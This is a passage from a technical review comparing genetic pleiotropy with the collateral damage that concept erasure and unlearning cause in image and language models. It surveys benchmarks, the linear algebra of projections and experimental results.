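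Their second complaint is about what counts as an effect. In the yeast growth data, an effect counted only if the mutant grew worse in some environment than under normal conditions, so a mutant that grew slowly everywhere had no pleiotropy by this measure. From the same worm data, one research group found that the average gene caused 4.6 defects and described that as low, while another counted seven and wrote that pleiotropy "occurs extensively among genes".

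Small effects are a harder problem, because no experiment can detect all of them. Zhang calculates that to catch every effect that matters to evolution, a measurement of a moderately important trait in a population of a million would have to detect a change of 0.001%, which almost no method can do. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) takes this argument further with models in which every gene affects every trait, mostly by very little. After the usual significance tests, these models gave results similar to the real data, including the apparent grouping of genes and traits into modules. The L shape is therefore compatible with both restricted and universal pleiotropy. Zhang replies that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, since its defenders can always blame a missing effect on weak statistics. That is a fair objection to the claim that every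 gene affects every trait, but counts of the traits each gene affects are still unreliable because they miss small effects. The spread of effect sizes across all traits may be a better measure, which Zhang suggests is less sensitive to the precision of the instruments.

The number of traits a gene affects depends on how traits are counted, because many traits vary together. A tree's height and twice its height are clearly one trait, but it is less clear whether the lengths of the left arm and the left leg are one trait or two. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 184 traits of cell shape and sorted them into 28 clusters of correlated traits. Deleting the gene *CRZ1* altered 46 traits, which fell into only 16 clusters. How traits are grouped matters even more in human genetics. *Functional Determinants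 and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of the same large British health database. One grouped traits by medical domain and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the genome, while the other grouped them by how strongly they correlate and found it in 5.4%.

The number of traits that a gene appears to affect depends on which traits researchers test. Likewise, the number of abilities that a model appears to lose when a developer removes a concept depends on which abilities the developer tests. A developer who discards every edit that makes the model incoherent, then averages the side effects of the rest, makes the same omission as a pleiotropy study that leaves out lethal genes.

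Liu and colleagues found that side effects also depend on the rest of the genome. They knocked out the same 100 genes in two strains of yeast whose DNA differs by about 0.5%. All 100 code for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, so they probably have more side effects than most genes do. For the median knockout, only 15% of the changes in gene activity in the first strain also appeared in the second. The shared changes were more often direct, with about 11% involving known targets of the missing protein, compared with 1% of the unshared changes. Knocking out a gene in one strain is therefore a good way to learn its main function, but not to predict its side effects in another strain.

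### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as legal language and recipes. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent many more concepts than any of its layers has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each concept is a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions can overlap. This works because most concepts are absent from any given text, so two overlapping ones seldom occur together and interfere.

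The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts, spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1, and the second is that of neuron 2. Neuron 1 takes part in all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero to remove A, B and C weaken to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), but later layers can still tell them apart. If the researcher instead sets neuron 2 to zero, A is unchanged, but B and C both become (−0.5, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference.

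Real layers have room for far more directions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions, the squared cosine averages 1/n, or about 0.001 when n is 1,024. Chance overlap is therefore small, and a model can represent many unrelated concepts with little interference. Related concepts may overlap much more, because the model can use what they have in common.

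A neuron that responds to both law and recipes loosely resembles serum albumin, with its separate abilities, while a direction used for both biology and medicine is more like the product of *HIS7*. A developer could in principle separate law from recipes by working with directions instead of neurons, but any edit that deletes a direction shared by biology and medicine affects both.

### What a projection removes from other concepts

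Projection, which deletes one direction from the activations, is simple enough for the damage to be worked out exactly. Let d be a unit vector for the concept to remove and c a unit vector for a concept to keep, and let their cosine be 0.6. Then c has a part along d and a part e at right angles to it:

c = 0.6d + 0.8e

The lengths are right because 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Projection deletes the part along d:

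c′ = c − (c · d)d = 0.8e

The retained concept keeps 0.8 of its length and loses 36% of its squared length. The second figure has a practical meaning. If a later layer detects the concept by taking the product of the activations with c, it used to get c · c = 1 and now gets c · c′ = 0.64. For a concept at right angles to d, c · d is zero and nothing changes. In general the remaining length is √(1 − cos²):

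| Cosine with the removed direction | Length kept | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 81% |

Because the loss grows with the square of the cosine, slight overlaps cause almost no loss, and most of the damage is to a few close neighbors. But slight overlaps add up when a developer removes many directions. Ablating 100 orthogonal directions in a 1,024-dimensional space removes about 10% of an unrelated concept's squared length on average.

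Edits that redirect a concept spread in a similar way. The smallest change to a matrix W that moves its output for a unit embedding c to a chosen value v\* is

W_new = W + (v\* − Wc)cᵀ

For another unit embedding e, the output changes by (v\* − Wc)(c · e). If "doctor" and "teacher" have a cosine of 0.6, an edit to "doctor" changes the output for "teacher" by 60% as much. The spillover is proportional to the cosine itself, so weak overlaps matter more than they do in a projection.

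Neither formula directly predicts how much ability the model loses. Later layers may rescale a weakened signal and use it as before, or a small loss may change the outcome of a close decision. The formulas also cover only direct overlap. A model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry may do badly in pharmacology because pharmacology builds on chemistry, even if the two use separate directions. The sickle cell mutation similarly damages organs indirectly, through the misshapen red blood cells it produces.

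### A controlled test

Researchers have long suspected that entanglement, the sharing of representations or parameters between target and retained knowledge, causes collateral damage. This is hard to test on an existing model because comparing topics with different amounts of overlap also changes the data, and comparing removal methods changes the algorithm. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and algorithms the same and changed the model.

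They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else was the retain set. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which other researchers had designed as a removal method. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During SGTM, training proceeds as follows:

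1. On a biology article, only the reserved parts learn.
2. On a random 10% of the other articles, the program switches the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. On the remaining 90% of the other articles, the whole model learns as usual.

The first model was trained without SGTM. The others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, with ordinary training for any earlier steps. Wybitul and colleagues did not delete the reserved parts afterwards, because they used SGTM only to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

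To check that it had done so, they fed sample articles from two sets at a time into each model. For each article they averaged the activations of the last layer over all tokens and scaled the result to length 1. Every article thus became a point, and every set a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. A lower score means less entanglement.
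- Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity function that is high for nearby points. It adds the average similarity within each cloud and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero if the clouds coincide and rises as they separate.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines. On each line it measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, and then it averages the squared distances.

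On all three measures, biology moved away from the retain set as the share of SGTM rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. The retain and adjacent sets, which SGTM treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to unlearn biology from every model with three methods. The first was weighted gradient ascent, which concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third, RMU, pushes activations on the forget set towards random vectors. They tried four to six settings per method and repeated each with five random seeds. To make the comparison fair, they took measurements at the point where a model's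 error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means its typical probability for the correct token had fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in error on the retain set at that point.

| Method | Retain cost in the least entangled models, compared with the most entangled | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | The clearest result, with the same two groups of models |
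| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower | The standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | The costs are tiny, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the less entangled group |

The result for gradient ascent is strong. The 1.3-fold difference could be chance, although it is in the same direction. RMU did about a hundred times less damage to the retain set than weight divergence did, so reducing that damage fourfold would make little practical difference. On the adjacent articles, which no method tried to protect, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. Weight divergence gave the same order, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

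Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, and so may have changed more than the entanglement. For example, SGTM gathers biology knowledge into a few reserved parts of the model, so unlearning may do less damage simply because the weights it most needs to change are in one place. The experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from entanglement in the representations. They also trained only one model for each share of SGTM, since the five seeds repeated only the unlearning. The results from the two yeast strains are a reason to train a second set of models. Still, the experiment rules out differences in data and algorithm as the explanation, which earlier work could not do.

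### Genes have boundaries

Concept ablation differs from gene knockout in how clearly the thing being removed is defined. A gene has a known position in the DNA, so two laboratories can knock out *CRZ1* and agree that they have disabled the same gene, even if they disagree about how many traits it affects. A knockout can still affect neighboring genes. *Genomic Considerations for the Modification of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes this problem in the yeast deletion collection, whose makers replaced each deleted gene with a drug-resistance gene. The insertion disturbed the activity of a neighboring gene at an estimated 7–15% of the sites. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, pooled about 14,500 yeast screens and found that the similarity between two knockouts depends on the distance between the genes. Biologists can find such errors because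 they know where each gene is.

A direction has no such independent identity. The analyst picks example texts and a way of computing a direction from them, and other choices give another direction. Even the cosine between two concepts depends on a decision about the baseline. Suppose that the average activations on two subjects are

a = (5, 1, 0) and b = (5, 0, 1)

If two subjects are represented by the vectors a = (5, 1, 0) and b = (5, 0, 1), their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96, and projecting out the direction of a removes 92% of b's squared length. But both vectors share the 5, which may be present in any English text. Subtracting (5, 0, 0) from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0, so projecting out the first doesn't change the second. The same network can therefore make the subjects look almost inseparable or independent, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the shared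 component first.

In *On knowing a gene*, Kwon, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose replacing fixed lists of gene functions with vectors learned from data, similar to how language models represent words with several meanings. If biologists did this, a gene's functions would depend on the data and the method, as directions in a model do, although the genes themselves would stay fixed.

Wybitul and colleagues compared whole sets of articles instead of choosing a direction, but they still had to decide which articles were about biology. They used Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier, and they suspect that the adjacent articles contained biology that the classifier had not labelled.

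## Damage to other concepts in image models

If overlapping representations cause collateral damage, erasing a concept from an image model should most damage the concepts that resemble it. The usual tests can't detect this because they check only the erased object and a few unrelated ones. For example, a model that has lost "garbage truck" passes if it can still draw a church and a golf ball. Since 2025, several research groups have also tested concepts similar to the erased one.

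### Losses near the erased object

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It covers 79 everyday objects from the photo collection COCO, grouped into 11 parent classes such as vehicle and furniture. A prompt can also give the object a size, a color and a material, each with three possible values or none. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red metallic car", and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four pictures per prompt, for a total of 20,224.

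The concepts form a tree. Erasing "car" should also remove everything below it, such as "red car", and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. Four vision models checked the pictures. CLIP scored how well each picture matched a text, and the other three answered questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

Saha and colleagues tested ESD, UCE, MACE and three other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of those three, RECE solves for the new weights directly, as UCE does, SPM adds very small adapters, and AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP found the requested object.

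| Model | Concepts meant to go | Concepts meant to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

The other three vision models gave similar figures, so accuracy on retained concepts fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Weaker erasure did not guarantee better preservation, since SPM was the worst at both erasing the target concepts and preserving the others.

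Saha and colleagues found that accuracy on retained concepts was lowest close to the erased target and recovered with distance. This held for both of their measures of distance, the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the two prompts and the number of attributes that differ. After they erased "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

*EMMA* supports the pattern but found much smaller losses than SEE, although both tested the same methods and the same 79 objects on the same version of Stable Diffusion. For each erased object, *EMMA* tested 15 random objects and the five that ChatGPT considered most similar. The original model drew about 94% of both groups correctly. UCE lowered this to 93% for the random objects and 86% for the similar ones, MACE to 92% and 79%, and ESD to 88% and 75%. The prompts probably explain much of the difference from SEE. *EMMA*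 used plain prompts such as "an image of a dog", whereas nearly all of SEE's prompts include attributes, which the erased object may share. SEE's figures therefore shouldn't be read as the failure rate on ordinary requests.

Similarity doesn't explain all of the damage. In *EMMA*, the original model drew 68% of randomly chosen art styles correctly, but only 31% after ESD erased some other style. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Forget-Me-Not lowered accuracy on random objects by 18 points and failed to erase the target at all. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) maps how erasing each concept affects each of the others. Most effects are local, but almost any erasure harms a few concepts that the model already drew poorly. Erasing concept A may also harm concept B more than erasing B harms A, so the cosine between them, which is the same in both directions, can't predict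 the damage by itself.

### Subclasses that survive and attributes that move

After a parent class is erased, image models can mostly still draw its members. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, bicycles and their variants, the edited models still drew vehicles in 92–95% of the pictures, compared with 96% for the original. For seven of the 11 parent classes, accuracy stayed above 80% with every erasure method. Only kitchen and indoor objects fell much further, to between 57% and 66%. One level down, models with "bird" erased also still drew a red bird.

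Erasing "blue couch" can also affect "blue chair", while erasing "bird" can leave "red bird" intact. The edits seem to affect prompts that resemble the erased one, regardless of the objects' category. Redirecting the word "vehicle" is unlikely to change what "bicycle" contributes unless the two embeddings overlap. Developers can also erase the members of a category, but when Saha and colleagues erased all 63 attribute variants of "couch" and "teddy bear" at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

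The other side effect appears when a prompt names two objects. After a model has had "bench" erased, a request for a wooden bench and a bird can produce a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. To measure it, they gave the erased object an attribute, added a retained object to the prompt, and checked whether the retained object took on the attribute. Diffusion models make this mistake even without erasure, and the original model made it in 35% of the pictures. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM.

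Attention maps suggest how this happens. In the bench example, the regions attending to "wooden" were on the bench before the edit and on the bird after it. The word remains in the prompt after the object it described is gone. Saha and colleagues conclude that effective erasure comes with leakage. Their comparison of methods doesn't support this, because SPM and ESD erased the least and leaked the most.

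### Pictures that are recognizable but worse

SEE still counts a tiger with a misplaced leg as a tiger. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of damage using EraseBench, a set of more than 100 concepts chosen for how they relate to an erased one. A language model wrote over ten prompts for each concept, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the retained concepts for the original model and three erasure methods. One of these methods, Receler, trains small adapters using adversarial prompts.

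| Relation | Erased, then tested | Original | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking objects | Cat, then tiger | 85% | 66% | 64% | 65% |
| Artists with similar styles | Van Gogh, then Cézanne | 69% | 49% | 27% | 23% |
| Members of one category | Goldfish, then guppy | 92% | 67% | 60% | 37% |
| Familiar pairs | Sun, then moon | 89% | 71% | 65% | 58% |

UCE did far less damage, keeping 83% for similar-looking objects and 86% for pairs, but it also erased less. Models edited with UCE still drew 42% of the erased objects in the first group, compared with 8% for Receler.

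UCE's good accuracy does not reflect the damage it does to picture quality. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score pictures for visible flaws and general appeal, where higher is better on both. After UCE erased "cat", the flaw score for related animals fell from 88 to 72, slightly below MACE (74) and AdvUnlearn (75). The appeal score fell from 81 to 74. The animals often still appeared, but cropped, blurred or with misaligned body parts. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared 50 pairs of pictures from the original model and the model edited with UCE. They preferred the original for quality and freedom from distortion, and were closer to neutral on which picture fitted the prompt.

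Adding related concepts to the retain set, the list of concepts to preserve, only partly protects them. When Amara and colleagues added tiger, panther and similar animals while erasing "cat", images of the related concepts improved but still had flaws, and the model gradually began generating cats again. Adding unrelated concepts such as house and boat did not help. Erasing "cat" together with its synonyms did better than erasing one concept alone, with average flaw scores for related concepts of 78 and 72 respectively (higher is better).

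SEE and EraseBench complement each other. SEE varies the distance from the target in small steps, which can show damage fading with distance, and its two-object prompts reveal leakage. It covers only objects and attributes that a vision model can verify, so it omits artists and celebrities. EraseBench includes artists and measures quality, but it deliberately tests concepts likely to suffer, so its averages don't estimate the damage to a typical request. The sun and the moon lose about as much as similar-looking animals do, but EraseBench has no unrelated group for comparison, so it can't show whether the pairing caused the loss. *EMMA*'s random objects provide that comparison for similar concepts, though not for pairs.

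Most papers on new methods use a much blunter measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is better when lower. In *EMMA*, erasing objects with ESD improved the FID from 43 to 35, while accuracy on similar objects fell by 20 points. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026), erasing "garbage truck" with eight existing methods raised the FID on general captions only from 14.2 to between 14.4 and 17.7, yet several of the edited models could no longer draw a tow truck. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore adds a separate score for related concepts, such as "camera" after "gun" is erased.

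*EMMA* also tests whether erasure changes how a model depicts people in general, which neither SEE nor EraseBench covers. Its gender score measures how much more closely pictures of "a person" resemble pictures of men than pictures of women. ESD raised this score from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what was erased. *EMMA* also reports that ESD amplified ethnic bias, but most of the CLIP-based scores in the paper's table fell.

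### Leaving the shared part alone

Designers of new methods have tried to avoid the damage by removing less. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from AdaVD, a method that works while the model runs. In each cross-attention layer, AdaVD takes the value vector v that a token contributes and projects out the direction of the target's value t. Upman and colleagues argue that t mixes what is specific to the target with what it shares with others, such as the general look of cartoon characters or the structure of a face. Their method, CARE, looks for a better direction:

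1. Record the value t of the target and the values of a few retained concepts, called anchors (six by default), at each layer and token position.
2. Stack the M anchor values as the rows of a matrix B and compute Σ = BᵀB/M + γI. This matrix is large along directions that the anchors use heavily.
3. Compute d = Σ⁻¹t, which shrinks the parts of t that the anchors share.
4. During a run, replace each value v with v′ = v − δ (d · v / d · d) d. The factor δ is close to zero unless v resembles t.

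Suppose the first of two coordinates represents what all cartoon characters share and the second represents what is specific to Snoopy. Then t = (1, 1), and every anchor is (1, 0). With γ = 0.2, Σ has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, so d points along (1, 6). With δ = 1, projecting t out of another character's value (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which keeps only half of the shared part. Projecting out d instead leaves (0.97, −0.16). Snoopy's own value becomes (0.81, −0.14), so it keeps most of the shared cartoon look but loses the part specific to Snoopy. A very large γ makes the anchors' effect negligible, which turns CARE back into AdaVD.

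On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE usually improved on AdaVD. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, CARE lowered the FID for Mickey Mouse from 5.7 to 4.4 and for Pikachu from 5.8 to 4.7, and the erasure was slightly stronger. The largest gain was on faces, where the FID for Tom Cruise after erasing Bruce Lee fell from 13.1 to 5.9. MACE's FID for Mickey was 118, so AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over older methods.

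Results with different anchors give the explanation some support. Unrelated anchors protected Tom Cruise less well than a bank of anchors chosen to share structure with the target without being too close to it. But closely related anchors did worst, both at erasing Bruce Lee and at preserving Tom Cruise, because they contained too much of what the method was supposed to remove. EraseBench's retain sets had a similar problem when the cats reappeared, so listing neighbors to protect works least well for the ones that most need protection.

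CARE has other limits. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did, leaving a CLIP score of 22.6, compared with 19.9 under AdaVD and 26.6 in the original model. CARE also preserved Andy Warhol's style slightly less well than AdaVD after the erasure of Van Gogh, and Anne Hathaway slightly less well after the erasure of Melania Trump. Its results are sensitive to γ, as Bruce Lee's CLIP score fell to 17 at a setting of 0.2 but stayed at 30, close to the unedited model's, at 0.1. Upman and colleagues did not test CARE for attribute leakage or the visible flaws that EraseBench measures.

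*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, DP, that makes a permanent edit. The paper first proves that UCE's preserve term can't fully protect a concept that overlaps with the target. A change to the target's output forces a change at least λ times as large on the retained concept, where λ measures the overlap between the two embeddings after a rescaling that takes all the listed concepts into account. DP builds a substitute out of safe concepts and then allows only edits that leave every listed embedding's output unchanged, the same constraint that SPEED uses.

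They erased each of ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the average loss of accuracy on the other nine, which are mostly unrelated:

| Method | Target still drawn | Loss on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| DP | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

ConceptPrune, the only one of the four that deletes weights, did the most damage, even though it is designed to spare weights that other content needs. DP's loss isn't zero, although its algebra should preserve the vectors on its list exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes in the surrounding words, so the vectors that reach the edited matrix differ from the listed ones.

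### Newer methods and newer models

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best recent methods do much less damage than ESD or ConceptPrune, at least in their designers' own tests. There is still a trade-off between erasing the target and preserving other content. *PEAK* (2026) compares its method with the earlier TraSCE on erasing Van Gogh's style. TraSCE left the style detectable in 1% of pictures but lowered accuracy on other content to 57%, while PEAK left the style in 14% and kept that accuracy at 82%. Edits restricted to the part of the picture where the target would appear can still weaken adjacent categories, according to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

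An independent comparison would help, and *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for one. The library runs 12 methods and nine measures under the same conditions. But its public leaderboard covers only the erasure of nudity, and its standard quality measures use general captions. One measure of retention accepts the user's own prompts, so a developer could use it to test near neighbors. Nearly all the built-in methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Mansi and colleagues leave version 2 and the larger SDXL to future work.

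Stable Diffusion 1 dates from 2022, and most of the evidence on side effects comes from it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 erasure methods with the models for which researchers have tested or adapted them. Twenty cover Stable Diffusion 1, six cover the newer model FLUX, and two cover Stable Diffusion 3. This is partly because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers (*EraseAnything++*, 2026), so methods that edit those layers can't be applied to it directly. *GEM* (2026) left Receler and another popular method out of its comparison because they did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

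The few results on FLUX are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that UCE lowered scores on other objects by only 2.2 points and DP by 0.6. But UCE also failed to erase 24% of the target objects, three times the share on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the researchers edited the embedding layers instead of cross-attention. The smaller loss may therefore reflect a weaker or different edit rather than a sturdier model. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), the paper that introduced DVE, reports heavier damage from erasing three objects from FLUX at once. After parachute, banana and Siamese cat were erased, accuracy on other objects was 22% with EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, 47% with an adapted ESD and 78% with DVE. Across ten such sets of three, accuracy ranged from 22% to 87%.

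Side effects in an old model may be a poor guide to those in a new one, as they were between the two yeast strains. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* repeats its mapping on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and again finds mostly local damage, along with a few concepts that are damaged no matter which concept is erased. But these fragile concepts, "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "projector", differ from those in the first model it mapped.

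## Damage to other knowledge in language models

Unlearning damages language models much as erasure damages image models, with the heaviest losses usually in knowledge closely related to the removed subject. These losses are easy to miss because many developers check a language model using a single average score across dozens of subjects.

### From the same field to fluent writing

*The WMDP Benchmark* removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two models and then tested them for losses in other knowledge. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects on which guessing gives 25%, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades conversations from 1 to 10. The table shows scores before and after applying the first version of the paper's method, which is based on novice and expert prompts.

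| Test | Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | Yi (34 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (target) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
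| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.20 | 7.65 → 7.11 |

Accuracy on ordinary virology fell to about the level of guessing in both models, although the researchers had wanted to preserve it. They attribute this to the retain set, which consisted of general Wikipedia text and so did not distinguish ordinary virology from hazardous virology. Accuracy on college biology, a less closely related subject, hardly changed in Zephyr. The larger model was no more resistant to damage, losing 38 points in computer security and 15 in computer science.

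A model can lose its fluency but keep much of its knowledge. LLMU, an older method, combines gradient ascent with training on random answers. It lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible, but the model still scored 45% on MMLU. MMLU scoring checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write a sentence can still do fairly well.

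### How an average hides a loss

An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. If a model loses 30 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing in the others, an average that weights subjects equally falls by about half a point, which looks like noise. Some researchers pool the questions instead, which gives larger subjects more weight. *ICCU* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, checks for collateral damage with one pooled score over roughly 14,000 questions. A subject with 140 questions makes up about 1% of that test, so a 30-point loss in it lowers the score by about 0.3 points.

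*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists the published scores for Zephyr before and after standard RMU, which uses a random vector. On MMLU, virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65% to 45%, but the overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. If all subjects were weighted equally, those two alone would account for 0.8 points of the one-point overall drop.

Later methods can have the same problem. *FALCON* (2025) reports that its method preserves a 6-billion-parameter model's general knowledge. Scores in history, economics and chemistry held steady, but the high-school biology score fell from 77.7% to 67.7%.

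Geneticists who measure pleiotropy count the traits that change significantly instead of averaging across traits, and developers could likewise count the MMLU subjects whose scores change significantly. But each subject has few questions, so its score is imprecise. *FALCON* reports a standard error of 4.8 points for high-school computer science, so even a ten-point fall there could be due to chance.

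### Gaps that fixed tests miss

Every model also gets the same MMLU questions, whatever its developers have removed. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) created new questions for each removal in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They took keywords from the removed texts, had a language model write harmless questions about them, and discarded any question answerable from those texts. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 10.

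After RMU, the average grade on 105 such questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers received the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences. The same unlearning lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point. Three other methods, which removed answers about drugs and weapons from another model, lowered the average grade from 7.3 to between 2.3 and 3.7.

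Ko and colleagues also report that, after RMU, the model's answers to 98.7% of another set of questions got the lowest grade. They built that set by training a program to search for questions that the unlearned model answers badly, and keeping only those it answered worst. The figure therefore shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are.

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the gaps. Fine-tuning one unlearned model on the questions it had failed improved its answers to them but also brought back some harmful content. They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. No harmful content returned, but the search program found new gaps in each of the three rounds. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that also accept images, although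 its tests focus on text.

### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, asked whether a developer could foresee the damage. They took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and grouped them into ten topics by similarity of meaning. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, each paired with a retain set of 50 other passages on the same topic. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods:

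- Gradient ascent, without a retain term.
- NPO (negative preference optimization), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the model forgets.
- UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget.

Su and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which doubles when the model's typical probability for the correct token halves. Gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget sets, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods. They also gave Llama a multiple-choice quiz on the passages after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, so by this measure topic made little difference outside the forget sets.

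To compare removals of different strength, they divided the damage to a tested set of passages by the damage to the forget set:

ρ = log(rise in perplexity on the tested set) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the tested set was damaged as much as the target. Llama's averages for other topics give a value of log 2.4 / log 5.2, or about 0.5.

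Three standard statistical models were then trained to predict ρ from 80 properties of the texts, such as their length and variety. The best single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, and damage was greater when the sets were closer. The embeddings came from a small separate model, so part of the damage could be predicted without looking inside Llama or Qwen.

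Su and colleagues set one topic aside to test the predictions. The best of the three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ on this topic, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would not know in advance which of the three to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen, for example, the three statistical models explained 26%, 50% and 75% of the variation.

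It is less clear how well the predictions rank removals by risk, because *PREUNLEARN* reports conflicting rank correlations for UNDIAL, apparently for the same test. One part of the paper gives at least 0.86 on both language models, while another gives 0.59 on Llama. In the second set of results, distance alone did as well as all 80 properties for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for the other two methods.

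The finding that distance matters agrees with the entanglement experiment, in which gradient ascent did less damage to models that kept biology more separate. But two texts can be similar in meaning without relying on many of the same weights in a particular model, so predicting damage from distance doesn't establish its cause. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, which may spread damage differently.

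### Words that set off a failure

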